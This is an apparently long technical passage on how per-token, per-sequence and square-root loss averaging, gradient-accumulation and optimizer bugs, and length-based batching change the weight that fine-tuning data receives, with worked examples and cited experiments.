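Reply lengths often vary in alignment data. In a dataset for honesty, for example, half the replies might be 20-token admissions of ignorance and the other half 980-token explanations. The admissions carry 2% of the weight if the loss is averaged per token, but half if it is averaged per conversation. A researcher who uses the per-token loss might conclude that the dataset fails to teach a model to admit ignorance, when the training gave those replies very little weight.

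### Likelihood or lessons

Per-token averaging has a statistical justification. A token's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, so the losses in a response add up to the negative logarithm of the whole response's probability. Minimizing the summed loss over a dataset therefore maximizes the probability of producing exactly those responses, which statisticians call the likelihood of the data. Dividing the sum by the total number of tokens doesn't change which model minimizes it. If the responses are a fair sample of how the model should behave, maximizing their likelihood teaches the model to produce each kind of response as often as it appears in the sample.

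The argument for per-sequence averaging is that each conversation teaches one lesson, so each should get the same weight. In a set of 1,000 examples of declining a dangerous request, a three-paragraph refusal is not obviously worth ten times as much as a one-sentence refusal. Per-sequence averaging also keeps a wordy writer or model from gaining influence over the training by producing longer responses.

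Both averages have well-known drawbacks. According to *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (Bie, Chen and colleagues, 2026), averaging over tokens lets long sequences dominate the gradient, while averaging over examples encourages brevity. The paper's model handles text and images, and its fine-tuning examples differed in length by up to two orders of magnitude.

A small calculation shows where the pull towards brevity comes from. Suppose that for one prompt the training data contain response *y* with frequency *q(y)*, and that *y* has *n(y)* tokens. Under per-sequence normalization, each of its tokens gets a weight proportional to 1/*n(y)*, so the model minimizes

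$$-\sum_y \frac{q(y)}{n(y)}\,\log p(y)$$

and the probabilities that minimize this expression are

$$p^*(y) = \frac{q(y)/n(y)}{\sum_{y'} q(y')/n(y')}$$

If the data pair a prompt with a 4-token reply half the time and a 16-token reply the other half, a model that minimizes the loss averaged per conversation gives the short reply 80% of the time. A model that maximizes the likelihood gives the short reply 50% of the time.

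The distortion could be serious for alignment data. Suppose half the borderline requests in a dataset get a 20-token refusal and the other half get a 400-token helpful reply. The same formula gives a refusal rate of 95%. A researcher could blame the dataset for the excess refusals when the cause was the way the loss was averaged.

The bias towards short replies appears only where the prompt does not determine the response. If every prompt has one suitable response, the weights cancel and a perfect fit is the same under either average. But real fine-tuning stops well short of a perfect fit, so the weights still affect which responses the model learns first and how well it learns them.

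Long responses may dominate training less than their token counts suggest. Once a long response is under way, the model can predict many of its tokens almost with certainty, and those tokens contribute almost nothing to the gradient. A response with 80% of the weight in the loss may therefore supply much less than 80% of the change to the model. A long response can also contain more to learn, as a proof contains more steps than a one-line answer, so some of its extra weight may be justified.

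Per-sequence averaging also doesn't help when the lesson is a small part of a long conversation. In the earlier example of a transcript from dataset B, 50 of 6,000 supervised tokens showed the model asking for permission. In a batch with one such transcript and one conversation from dataset A, those 50 tokens have 0.76% of the weight under per-token normalization. Under per-sequence normalization their share falls to 0.42%, because the whole transcript gets only as much weight as the shorter conversation.

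### Weights between the two extremes

A trainer can also choose a compromise. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), the report on a model trained on text and images, writes the options as one family:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{c} \frac{n_c^{\alpha}}{\sum_{c'} n_{c'}^{\alpha}}\;\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{t=1}^{n_c} \ell_{c,t}, \qquad \alpha \in \{1, \tfrac{1}{2}, 0\}$$

A conversation's weight is proportional to its supervised length raised to the power α. Setting α = 1 gives the per-token mean, α = 0 gives the per-sequence mean, and α = ½ weights each conversation by the square root of its supervised length. The table compares two conversations whose lengths differ by a factor of 100, the range Bie and colleagues describe.

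| α | Weight of the long conversation relative to the short one | Weight of a token in the short conversation relative to one in the long one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (per token) | 100 | 1 |
| ½ (square root) | 10 | 10 |
| 0 (per sequence) | 1 | 100 |

The square-root loss is a compromise between the per-token and per-sequence losses. Long conversations still count for more, and tokens in short replies still have more weight, but each imbalance is 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. The bias towards short replies is also weaker than under the per-sequence loss. In the example with replies of 4 and 16 tokens, a model that fits the square-root loss perfectly gives the short reply two thirds of the time, compared with 50% under the per-token loss and 80% under the per-sequence loss. The exponent ½ doesn't follow from any theorem, and a developer could choose any other value between 0 and 1.

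The Youtu team measured the effect during the pretraining stage that extends the model to sequences of 256,000 tokens. They trained one version with the per-token mean and another with square-root weighting, on 100 billion tokens each.

| Tests | Change with square-root weighting (points) |
|---|---|
| Text, average | 0.00 |
| Text: knowledge | +0.20 |
| Text: mathematics and reasoning | −0.07 |
| Text: code | −0.29 |
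| Images and text, average | +0.73 |
| Images and text: locating objects | +3.93 |
| Long documents and conversations, average | +0.46 |

Nearly all of the gain on image tests came from locating objects. The score on RefSpatial, a test of this skill, rose by 9.2 points, while every other category of image test moved by 0.25 points or less. Answers that give an object's position are usually short, so the square root may have helped by giving them more weight. *Youtu-VL 2.0* acknowledges that the experiment does not isolate which lengths produced the gain, so it cannot confirm this explanation. The team compared only α = 1 and α = ½, and pretraining may respond differently from SFT.

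Bie and colleagues use square-root weighting in SFT itself. Their model generates text by diffusion, which means that training hides some tokens in a response and the model learns to fill them in. They therefore count the hidden tokens in an example, not all its response tokens. With *S_j* as the summed loss of example *j* and *m_j* as its number of hidden tokens, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_j \beta_j S_j}{\sum_j \beta_j}, \qquad \beta_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m_j}}$$

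Each token gets a weight proportional to 1/√*m_j*, so an example with *m_j* tokens gets a total weight proportional to √*m_j*, as in the Youtu formula. The overall size of the loss differs, though. For the batch worked by hand above, treating every response token as hidden, the Youtu formula gives 0.67 and this one gives 5.33, eight times as much. Whether that factor matters depends on the optimizer.

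### Why more tokens do not mean a larger step

One might expect a batch with ten times as many tokens to change the model more. Under a mean loss it generally does not. Suppose that the gradient from each token is a common direction μ plus random noise, that the noise is independent from token to token, and that it has total variance σ². The expected squared length of the gradient over *n* tokens is then

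$$\text{mean loss: } \|\mu\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{sum loss: } n^2\|\mu\|^2 + n\,\sigma^2$$

When the loss is averaged over tokens, adding tokens reduces the noise in the gradient but doesn't change the component that the tokens' gradients share, so the gradient becomes more accurate and its norm falls slightly. When the loss is summed, the gradient's norm grows as tokens are added, eventually in proportion to their number.

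At 64 conversations per batch, dataset B has ten times as many supervised tokens per step as dataset A. With a mean loss, B's gradients would have about a third as much noise as A's, but the extra tokens would not make up for B's having fewer steps.

In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) averaged the loss over the tokens of each response and found that the gradients of individual instruction examples had smaller norms when the responses were longer. They suggest the explanation above, a shared direction plus noise that averages out, but doubt that the noise is independent, since the tokens of a response are related in meaning.

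This explains the bias in gradient-based data selection described earlier. LESS selects training examples whose gradients resemble those of a few examples from a target task. The usual measure of resemblance, the dot product, grows with the gradients' magnitudes as well as their agreement in direction, so it favours short examples, whose gradients tend to be larger. Xia and colleagues compared it with cosine similarity, which ignores magnitude.

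| Target test | Random: mean length | Random: score | Dot product: mean length | Dot product: score | Cosine: mean length | Cosine: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 105.4 | 46.5 | 11.3 | 47.3 | 15.1 | 50.2 |
| TydiQA (multilingual questions) | 105.4 | 52.7 | 19.7 | 52.3 | 44.4 | 56.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 105.4 | 38.9 | 19.0 | 37.4 | 101.2 | 41.5 |

With the dot product, the selected examples were a fifth of the usual length or less, and on two of the three tests they did worse than random ones. Cosine similarity gave better scores on all three. The examples selected for MMLU were still short, but that test's answers are single letters, so short examples may be the most relevant.

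Per-sequence averaging gives conversations equal weights, but it does not treat them entirely equally, because the same result implies that a short conversation contributes a larger and noisier gradient. For a batch with one response of 10 tokens and one of 1,000, under the noise model above, the per-sequence mean has about 25 times the noise variance of the per-token mean. Square-root weighting has only 1.7 times the variance, which is another argument for that compromise. These ratios would be smaller if noise were correlated within a response.

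### What Adam cancels

With plain gradient descent, summing the loss over the 38,400 supervised tokens in a batch from dataset A would make each step 38,400 times as large as averaging it would, and the researcher would have to divide the learning rate by 38,400 to compensate. Adam removes most of this difference because its update barely changes when every gradient is multiplied by the same factor.

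Dataset B would therefore gain little from a sum loss when a researcher trains on it alone. Its gradients would be about ten times as large as A's, but Adam would scale them down because they would be large at every step. B would gain more in a mixture, because the long and short conversations share one gradient and Adam cannot rescale them separately. A later section applies this to agent transcripts.

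Adam does not cancel differences in gradient size between one batch and the next. Suppose the gradients have been steady at size 1 and a batch with four times as many tokens arrives. Its gradient is still about 1 if the loss is averaged over tokens, but about 4 if the loss is summed. Adam keeps running averages of the gradients and of their squares, and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly these change. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the summed loss brings the average gradient to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 and the average square to 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 16 = 1.015. The update is then 1.3 / √1.015 = 1.29, or 29% larger than usual. A sum therefore gives a batch with more tokens more influence, as equal weight per token requires, whereas a mean gives every batch the same influence.

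Xia and colleagues' measurements show the same limit on Adam's rescaling. They calculated the update each example would cause, using running averages saved from a short warm-up run. Those averages do not adapt to a single example, and the updates shrank as responses got longer, just as the raw gradients did.

Gradient clipping can also undo the equivalence. Many trainers shorten any gradient longer than a threshold, often 1.0, to protect the run from sudden jumps. With that threshold, a mean gradient of length 0.5 is unchanged, but the corresponding sum over 38,400 tokens has length 19,200 and would be cut to 1.0. Almost every other batch would be cut to the same length before reaching Adam, so the sum would lose its main difference from the mean. A researcher who switches to a sum has to raise the threshold in proportion or turn clipping off.

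These effects can confound comparisons between losses as well as between datasets. *PriFT* (2026) compares several ways of weighting the tokens in a response unequally. Averaged over three training runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary SFT scored 23.3 and a reweighting method called TALR scored 36.6. But different weighting rules also produce losses of different average size, which could act like different learning rates.

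To check whether the size of the loss explained the new method's lead, the experimenters rescaled the weights to average 1, either within each batch or within each sequence, and kept all other settings the same. Both versions of the new method still beat all the others under either rescaling, so the size of the loss does not explain their lead. The check takes one extra run per method and would suit any comparison in which the loss changes along with the data.

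### How developers have chosen

In 2024 the developers of one family of open models adopted the plain sum because they found that their trainer's mean did not weight tokens consistently, an error the next section explains. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 with different losses, learning rates and numbers of passes. A sum with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best, and training for more than two passes brought no further gain. They also found that equal weight per token generally worked better for their early mixtures. They measured this by average scores on general tests, and a mixture with a wider range of lengths could favour another choice.

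NVIDIA used both averages in turn to train a 120-billion-parameter model meant largely for agents (*Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026). The team found that a single stage of SFT caused a "marked degradation" on tasks with a long input and a short output, such as answering a brief question about a long report, so they switched to two stages. The first stage averages the loss over all output tokens in a packed batch, to build strong reasoning. The second averages it within each conversation and then across conversations, so that long outputs no longer dominate.

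If a batch contains a 20,000-token chain of reasoning and a 50-token answer about a document, averaging the loss per token gives the reasoning 400 times the weight of the answer. The answer is also at a disadvantage in a packed batch, because its document takes up space that could have held many other conversations but adds nothing to the loss. Averaging per conversation gives the answer and the reasoning equal weight.

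*Nemotron 3 Super* reports that the second stage restored performance on these tasks and kept the reasoning ability, but it gives no scores in its account of the two losses. The second stage also changed more than the loss.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Per token | Per conversation |
| Length of packed sequences | 256,000 tokens | 512,000 tokens |
| Packed sequences per batch | 64 | 32 |
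| Added data | None | Long-context examples of up to 512,000 tokens |

The added long-context examples are a plausible alternative explanation. They give the model more practice with long inputs, and many contain questions about long collections of documents. To isolate the effect of the loss, the team would have needed to repeat the second stage with the per-token loss, keeping the data, sequence length and batch size the same. Without that run, the case is good evidence that developers of a large model saw a problem with short outputs, but weaker evidence that changing the loss fixed it.

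NVIDIA's next and larger model probably kept both losses. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes two stages of SFT "following Nemotron 3 Super", with new settings for each, but does not specify how either stage averages its main loss. It mentions a per-token calculation only for an auxiliary loss that trains the model to predict several tokens ahead. The first stage uses 204,800 packed sequences in batches of 64, or 3,200 steps, and the second uses 19,200, or 300 steps. If the first stage uses the per-token loss and the second uses the per-conversation loss, more than nine-tenths of the steps average the loss per token.

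### Measuring a dataset's share

The choice of average also determines what a dataset's share of a mixture means. For a specialised reasoning model that helped to train Ultra, NVIDIA set the mixture by tokens rather than by examples because response lengths varied so much between sources. Of 40 billion generated tokens, 58.75% came from science, about 24% from mathematics, about 10% from programming and 7.5% from general data. These percentages are also approximately the sources' shares of the training signal under a per-token loss, but under a per-conversation loss the shares would depend on how many conversations each source contains.

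Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) also measure a source by supervised tokens in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*. They trained a small Tamil and English chat model, and translation made up about a fifth of the supervised tokens in its final SFT data. They report that mixtures that gave translation too little weight did not help. Most of their translation examples are pairs of sentences, which tend to be much shorter than chat replies, so counting examples would have overstated translation's share of the training under a per-token loss.

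Suppose a developer mixes equal numbers of supervised tokens from 20-token translations and 1,000-token explanations, so that there are 50 translations for every explanation. A per-token loss gives each source half the weight, while a per-conversation loss gives the translations 98%. Switching the loss can therefore change what a comparison of mixtures measures, even if the files and the stated percentages stay the same.

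## Weighting errors from gradient accumulation and batching

A trainer can also apply a different average from the one the researcher chose, without warning. The usual cause is gradient accumulation, a way of computing one update from a batch that is too large for a processor's memory. The trainer splits the batch into smaller micro-batches, computes their gradients one at a time, and adds them up before changing the model's weights. Hugging Face's manual page *Gradient accumulation* describes four micro-batches of 8 conversations, which should produce the same update as a single batch of 32. The updates match only if the trainer divides the losses by the right number.

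### A mean of means

Suppose a trainer splits a batch into *G* micro-batches, and micro-batch *g* has *n_g* supervised tokens whose losses add up to *S_g*. The per-token mean for the whole batch is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_{g} S_g}{\sum_{g} n_g}$$

A trainer that handles one micro-batch at a time does not know how many tokens the others contain. The easy mistake is to average within each micro-batch and then average the results:

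$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\frac{S_g}{n_g}$$

Averaging the mean losses of the micro-batches gives every micro-batch the same weight, however many supervised tokens it has. If micro-batch *g* has *n_g* supervised tokens and the average micro-batch has n̄, each supervised token in *g* gets n̄/*n_g* times its proper weight.

To illustrate the effect, we can add two 40-token replies to the two-conversation batch from the previous section. The batch then has replies of 4, 16, 40 and 40 tokens, with summed losses of 4, 8, 12 and 12, so the true per-token mean is 36/100 = 0.36. The table shows what the naive formula gives for different splits.

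| Micro-batches (reply lengths) | Means | Naive loss | Weight of a token in the 4-token reply | Weight of a token in a 40-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 16, 40 and 40 together | 0.36 | 0.360 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 4 and 16; 40 and 40 | 0.60; 0.30 | 0.450 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| 4 and 40; 16 and 40 | 0.364; 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.011 | 0.011 or 0.009 |
| Each reply alone | 1.0; 0.5; 0.3; 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.063 | 0.006 |

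With one reply in each micro-batch, the naive formula gives exactly the per-sequence mean, so a researcher who asked for per-token normalization would have trained with per-sequence normalization. The two splits into pairs give something in between that depends on which replies share a micro-batch.

The size of the error has a simple form. Writing *m_g* for the mean loss of micro-batch *g*,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{naive}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(n_g, m_g)}{\bar{n}}$$

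The naive loss is too high when micro-batches with more tokens have a lower loss per token, as in the example, and too low when they have a higher one. Even when the covariance is zero and the reported loss is right, individual tokens still have the wrong weights.

Larger micro-batches reduce the problem because long and short conversations average out. If the standard deviation of reply length is *c* times the mean, and each micro-batch holds *k* randomly chosen conversations, the token count per micro-batch varies by about *c*/√*k* of its mean. With *c* = 1, this variation is 100% for one conversation per micro-batch and 25% for 16.

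### Packing, processors and memory

The error does no harm when every micro-batch has the same number of supervised tokens. Pretraining comes close to this, because trainers pack text into full sequences and every token enters the loss. In SFT, replies vary in length, so almost every update weights tokens incorrectly. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning software inherited the faulty formula from pretraining code, where nobody had reason to notice it.

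Packing does not fully prevent weighting errors in SFT either, because masking leaves full sequences with different numbers of supervised tokens. A packed sequence of 40,000 processed tokens holds 40 conversations from dataset A, with 24,000 supervised tokens in total. A sequence of the same length holds only one transcript from dataset B, with 6,000 supervised tokens. If each sequence is its own micro-batch, the naive formula gives each supervised token from B four times the weight of one from A.

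Training on several processors causes the same error if each processor divides by the token count of its own part of the batch before the software averages the gradients. The result is again a mean of means. A batch of 64 conversations on 64 processors gets per-sequence weights, while the same batch on one large processor could get per-token weights. Two laboratories could therefore run the same script with the same batch size and get different models because one had more processors.

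The split into micro-batches usually depends on sequence length, which is the greatest danger for dataset comparisons. A researcher might fit eight conversations from dataset A into memory at once but only one transcript from dataset B. Both runs would have a nominal batch size of 64, but the run on A would use something close to a per-token mean and the run on B a per-sequence mean. If reply lengths vary within each dataset, the comparison changes the normalization along with the data.

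The remedy is to count tokens before dividing. Each processor adds up its losses without averaging and shares its token count with the others, and all of them divide by the total. In the corrected code from Limozin and colleagues, the loss on processor *k* is

$$\mathcal{L}_k = D\,\frac{S_k}{N}$$

where *S_k* is that processor's summed loss, *N* the number of supervised tokens on all processors, and *D* the number of processors. The factor *D* cancels the later averaging of gradients. Per-sequence normalization needs the equivalent correction with a count of conversations, which matters when packing puts different numbers of them into each micro-batch.

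### The 2024 reports

A researcher described the problem in 2021, but standard libraries still had it in October 2024, when Benjamin Marie noticed that training with gradient accumulation gave a higher loss than training on full batches. *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), by the fine-tuning software developer Unsloth, confirmed this by splitting a batch of 16 in five different ways and finding that more accumulation steps always gave a higher loss. The loss curves coincided once the developers removed the division by token count, so the denominator caused the discrepancy, not rounding error, which had been a popular explanation.

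Unsloth also checked whether the error changed the trained model by training an adapter with each split and measuring how far its weights ended up from those of the full-batch run. The distance grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of accumulation steps rose, compared with 0.0068 for rounding alone. These distances don't measure whether the models behaved differently.

Hugging Face's trainers had an incomplete fix by October 17. sbwww pointed out in *Add DDP token averaging for equivalent non-parallel training similar to #34191*, a request to the library's developers, that the new code counted tokens across micro-batches but still averaged separately across processors. According to Hugging Face's current manual, the trainer synchronises token counts across all processors by default. A custom loss function can still bring the error back, because the trainer divides the loss by the number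 of accumulation steps unless the function uses the total token count that the trainer supplies. Alignment researchers who mask or reweight particular tokens often write such functions.

*Tulu 3* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned with its developers' own software did worse than models trained in other settings, such as on Google's TPUs. The developers traced most of the gap to how Hugging Face's library averaged the loss, and switched to the summed loss described in the previous section.

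*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that developers repeatedly patched the accumulation error, but it kept reappearing. The paper also describes a related fault caused by padding. When researchers used the same token for padding and for the end of a reply, as one library's examples did, the trainer masked both. The end-of-reply token then had no weight, so the models never learned to stop. A dataset could look useless for that reason alone on a test that counts unfinished answers as wrong.

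### Weakened baselines in mixed-policy research

The clearest case of a misleading conclusion comes from research on mathematical reasoning. The standard recipe is SFT on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and is rewarded for correct ones. Several papers reported that mixed-policy methods, which combine the two kinds of training in a single stage, beat both SFT alone and the standard recipe.

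Limozin and colleagues found that many of these papers had used weak SFT baselines, and traced much of the weakness to two software bugs. One was the mean-of-means error in the training framework OpenRLHF. The other was in DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training large models. To save memory on the graphics processor, DeepSpeed can keep the optimizer's running averages in ordinary computer memory, and must then copy the gradients there. After a change in September 2024, it copied only the gradients from the first micro-batch. If a processor split its share of the batch into four micro-batches, three quarters of the examples had no effect on the update. Someone had pointed out the bug in a comment on the original change, according to DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, but it was not fixed until 2026.

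To measure each bug's effect, Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 math problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They fixed the bugs separately and together, with three seeds per version, and averaged the scores on five math tests and one general test. They also trained the model with verl, an independent framework.

| SFT software | Average score | Standard deviation across seeds |
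|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 | 0.1 |

The optimizer bug accounts for about 5 of the 5.7 points. Fixing the averaging added 0.8 points on its own and 0.6 after the optimizer fix, about the size of the variation between seeds. Three seeds are too few to establish this improvement, though Limozin and colleagues call it measurable. Detecting a 0.8-point difference at the noise level of the first two rows would take about 18 runs of each version, by the formula given earlier.

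The averaging error may matter more for other data. All the solutions in this experiment were long chains of reasoning, averaging about 4,200 tokens and at most 8,192. A mixture of one-line refusals and agent transcripts would vary much more in length, which would make the errors in the weights much larger.

The bugs misled researchers because the optimizer bug affected only one side of the comparison. The SFT baselines ran in software that uses DeepSpeed, while the mixed-policy methods ran in verl, which does not. The averaging error was present on both sides, since Limozin and colleagues also had to patch it in the code of two mixed-policy methods.

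Another baseline was weak because of its training settings. The SFT baseline in the paper that introduced SRFT, a mixed-policy method, used a tenth of the corrected runs' learning rate, twice their batch size and a different schedule. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced those settings in verl, the model scored 48.3, compared with 53.8 under better settings. That 5.5-point drop is about as large as the drop from the two bugs together. With the better baseline, SRFT's lead over SFT on these six tests shrinks from 7.6 points to 2.1.

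The table shows the corrected ranking. The mathematics column averages six tests, the other Qwen column averages three tests of science and general knowledge, and the Llama column covers five mathematics tests. Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY and ReLIFT once each and took the other mixed-policy methods' scores from the original papers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B: mathematics |
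|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning (corrected) | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| SFT alone (corrected) | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |

The two-stage recipe leads by 3.8 points in mathematics with Qwen and by 22.2 with Llama, though SRFT remains ahead on the other subjects. LUFFY's paper reported a higher mathematics score of 50.1, but this would still be below the score for corrected SFT alone.

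This comparison is also imperfectly matched, because every method got 500 steps of reinforcement or mixed training, but the two-stage recipe got three passes of SFT first. Limozin and colleagues therefore tested a shorter version of the recipe, cutting the reinforcement stage to 50 steps and raising its learning rate. It scored 55.6 in mathematics with a little over half the computation of LUFFY and less than half that of ReLIFT, so the extra SFT does not explain the lead over those two.

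Even with the correction, mixed-policy training might still help a model that has already gone through proper SFT, but none of the papers tested this. ReLIFT's exact SFT configuration is unpublished and HPT's paper gives few details, so Limozin and colleagues could only assume that the bugs affected those baselines.

A bug that affects both sides of a dataset comparison can still bias it. Suppose a researcher trains on datasets A and B with the faulty optimizer on one processor, again with 64 conversations per batch. If memory holds eight conversations at a time from A but only one from B, each update uses 8 of the 64 conversations when training on A and 1 of the 64 when training on B, and the bug discards the rest.

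### Grouping examples by length

Even in a trainer with no bug, the way batches are formed can change how much each token counts, because a per-token mean gives each token more weight in batches with fewer tokens. Song, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rethinking Length-Based Training* that this weighting effect can look like a benefit from arranging the data well.

Song and colleagues studied speech models, which predict a sequence of tokens that encode sound. Researchers often train such models on short recordings first, on the theory that these are easier. This also puts recordings of similar length in the same batch. To separate the effect of order from the effect of grouping, Song and colleagues trained an 87-million-parameter model on batches of 64 recordings. During the first pass, they grouped recordings of similar length but presented the batches in random order. After that pass,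 the batches were random. The control used random batches throughout.

Grouping lowered perplexity from 31.857 to 31.682, averaged over eight seeds. Presenting the same grouped batches from short to long gave 31.801, so the ordering removed part of the gain. In a separate experiment with fixed batches, sorting them by length in the first pass made no significant difference, and sorting them in every pass made the model worse.

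Song and colleagues then repeated the comparison, this time dividing each batch's summed loss by the same constant so that every token had the same weight in every batch.

| | Mean over each batch | Same weight for every token |
|---|---|---|
| Random batches | 31.857 | 31.856 |
| Grouped by length in the first pass | 31.682 | 31.880 |
| Change from grouping | −0.175 | +0.024 |

With equal weights, there was no statistically significant gain (the remaining difference was 0.024). The effect of grouping was in the same direction for all eight seeds.

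The design isolates the cause by changing the grouping and the loss separately. If the model benefited from batching recordings of similar length, the benefit should have remained when the loss changed, since the grouping policy stayed the same. If the new loss were simply worse for training, perplexity should also have risen with random batches, but there it changed by only 0.001. The overall size of the loss hardly changed either, because the constant was close to the average token count of a batch. The unequal weights are therefore the best explanation.

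The batch statistics support this. In random batches, token counts varied by only 3.8% of their mean, as the *c*/√*k* rule predicts, since the recordings varied by 30.9% and *k* was 64. Grouping raised the variation between batches to 30.9%, and tokens in the shortest quarter of recordings then had, on average, 2.87 times the weight of those in the longest quarter. With two other tokenizers, which produced sequences of nearly equal length, grouping made no significant difference under the ordinary loss.

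Perplexity improved by only about 0.5%, and Song and colleagues trained small models from scratch, so the experiment cannot show how large the effect would be in SFT. Some control runs also stopped early and took up to 14% fewer updates than the grouped runs. But the same mechanism applies to SFT, and Hugging Face's trainer offers grouping by length because it reduces padding. If datasets A and B were mixed, grouping would produce some batches of 64 advice conversations from A, with 38,400 supervised tokens, and others of 64 transcripts from B, with 384,000. Under a per-token mean, a token from A would have ten times the weight of a token from B. If A and B shared each batch, their tokens would have equal weight. Grouping by length could therefore change which dataset appears to help.

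### Checks that reveal weighting errors

A researcher can test for these errors by running the same batch through the trainer several times, splitting it into micro-batches differently each time. Each run must start from the same weights, with dropout and any other randomness turned off. The loss and gradient should then be the same in every run, apart from rounding. The batch needs conversations of very different lengths, because the mean-of-means error disappears when every micro-batch has the same number of supervised tokens.

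NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* includes a test of this kind. The test computes the loss for 16 tokens at once, then as groups of 10 and 6, and raises an error if the two results differ. The guide to Accelerate, Hugging Face's library for training on several processors, compares the weights after an update. In its example, one processor has 52 tokens and the other has 84, and the updated weights match those from a single batch of 136 tokens to four decimal places.

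Comparing the gradient element by element, or the weights after one update, is safer than comparing the loss on one batch or the size of the gradient. The trainer computes the loss before the optimizer acts, so the faulty DeepSpeed optimizer would have passed a test that compared the loss on one batch. Comparing only the gradient's size can also miss an error. When Limozin and colleagues repaired the two bugs separately, the averaging bug made the training loss more erratic but had no visible effect on the gradient's size, while the optimizer bug shifted the loss and made the gradient much too small. DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step*, which corrects a related bug, compares the weights after one update. Before the fix, the largest difference between a weight and its correct value was 0.002, about twice the learning rate. Afterwards it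 was less than 0.00000001.

A short training run can expose errors that build up over several updates. DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1* describes another bug, in which processors failed to share the gradient of the last micro-batch. Its discoverer trained a small model twice for ten updates on two processors, with a batch size of 64 each time. The training loss was 6.896 when each processor handled two conversations at a time and 6.999 when each handled eight. The fix reduced the gap from 0.103 to 0.0002, the same gap as in a control without DeepSpeed.

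Splitting a batch differently will not reveal an error that affects every split equally, such as a masked end-of-reply token. Training the same model in a second, independently written framework can catch some of these errors, and Limozin and colleagues used this method to confirm that their repaired baseline was correct. If that takes too much compute, the researcher can log the number of supervised tokens in every micro-batch for each dataset. The ratio n̄/*n_g* shows how far a mean-of-means error would have distorted the weights, without retraining. Other researchers can make a similar estimate for a published comparison if the paper gives the total batch size, micro-batch size, number of processors and software version.

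## Long agent transcripts in a training mixture

Even when the trainer weights every token as intended, a small number of long agent transcripts can supply most of a mixture's supervised tokens. For example, 1,000 transcripts from dataset B mixed with 9,000 short conversations make up 10% of the examples but 53% of the supervised tokens. The table adds two more ways of counting, with the short conversations taken from dataset A.

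| Counted by | Dataset A | Dataset B | Share from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Square root of each conversation's supervised tokens | 220,000 | 77,000 | 26% |
| Supervised tokens | 5.4 million | 6 million | 53% |
| Processed tokens | 9 million | 40 million | 82% |

B's share of the loss is 10% with per-conversation averaging, 26% with square-root weighting and 53% with per-token averaging. Processing the transcripts takes roughly four fifths of the computation, whichever loss the developer picks.

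More generally, let transcripts make up a fraction *f* of the conversations and have *k* times as many supervised tokens as the others. A loss that weights each conversation by its length to the power α gives the transcripts a share of

$$\frac{f\,k^{\alpha}}{f\,k^{\alpha} + (1 - f)}$$

Under a per-token loss, transcripts supply half the weight when they make up a fraction *f* = 1/(*k* + 1) of the conversations. That is 9% when *k* is 10 and 2% when *k* is 50. To hold B to a tenth of the supervised tokens, the developer would have to keep only 100 of its 1,000 transcripts.

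### How long real transcripts are

A paper could report its share of agent data as a percentage of records, of tokens in the datasets, or of tokens used in training. These percentages can differ widely when agent transcripts are much longer than the other data. In *TrajLong*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on several public datasets, including 5,115 software-engineering transcripts from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection (309 million tokens) and 207,865 ordinary chats from UltraChat (247 million tokens). The average transcript was about 51 times as long as the average chat. The transcripts made up 0.4% of all records and 5% of all tokens, but 10% of the tokens used in training after the researchers set how often to sample each source.

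Agent transcripts also vary in length, both within and between datasets. *Occamy-1.0* (Accio Team, 2026) describes a model for office work trained on about 15,000 transcripts. General and long-horizon tasks supplied 42.3% of the transcripts but 72.5% of the tokens, while short tool-calling tasks supplied 49.5% of the transcripts but 16.8% of the tokens. Transcripts of web research average 12,400 tokens in *LiteResearcher* (2026), and the median tool-use transcript in *Davinci-Tool* (2026) has 9,284 tokens. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), records of agents developing scientific ideas average about 116,000 tokens.

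| Source | Agent's task | Transcripts | Tokens per transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Davinci-Tool* | Using tools | About 30,400 | 9,284 (median) |
| *LiteResearcher* | Web research | 68,231 | 12,400 (mean) |
| Peng and colleagues | Search | 159,017 | 65,910 (mean) |
| Peng and colleagues | Programming | 127,153 | 82,590 (mean) |
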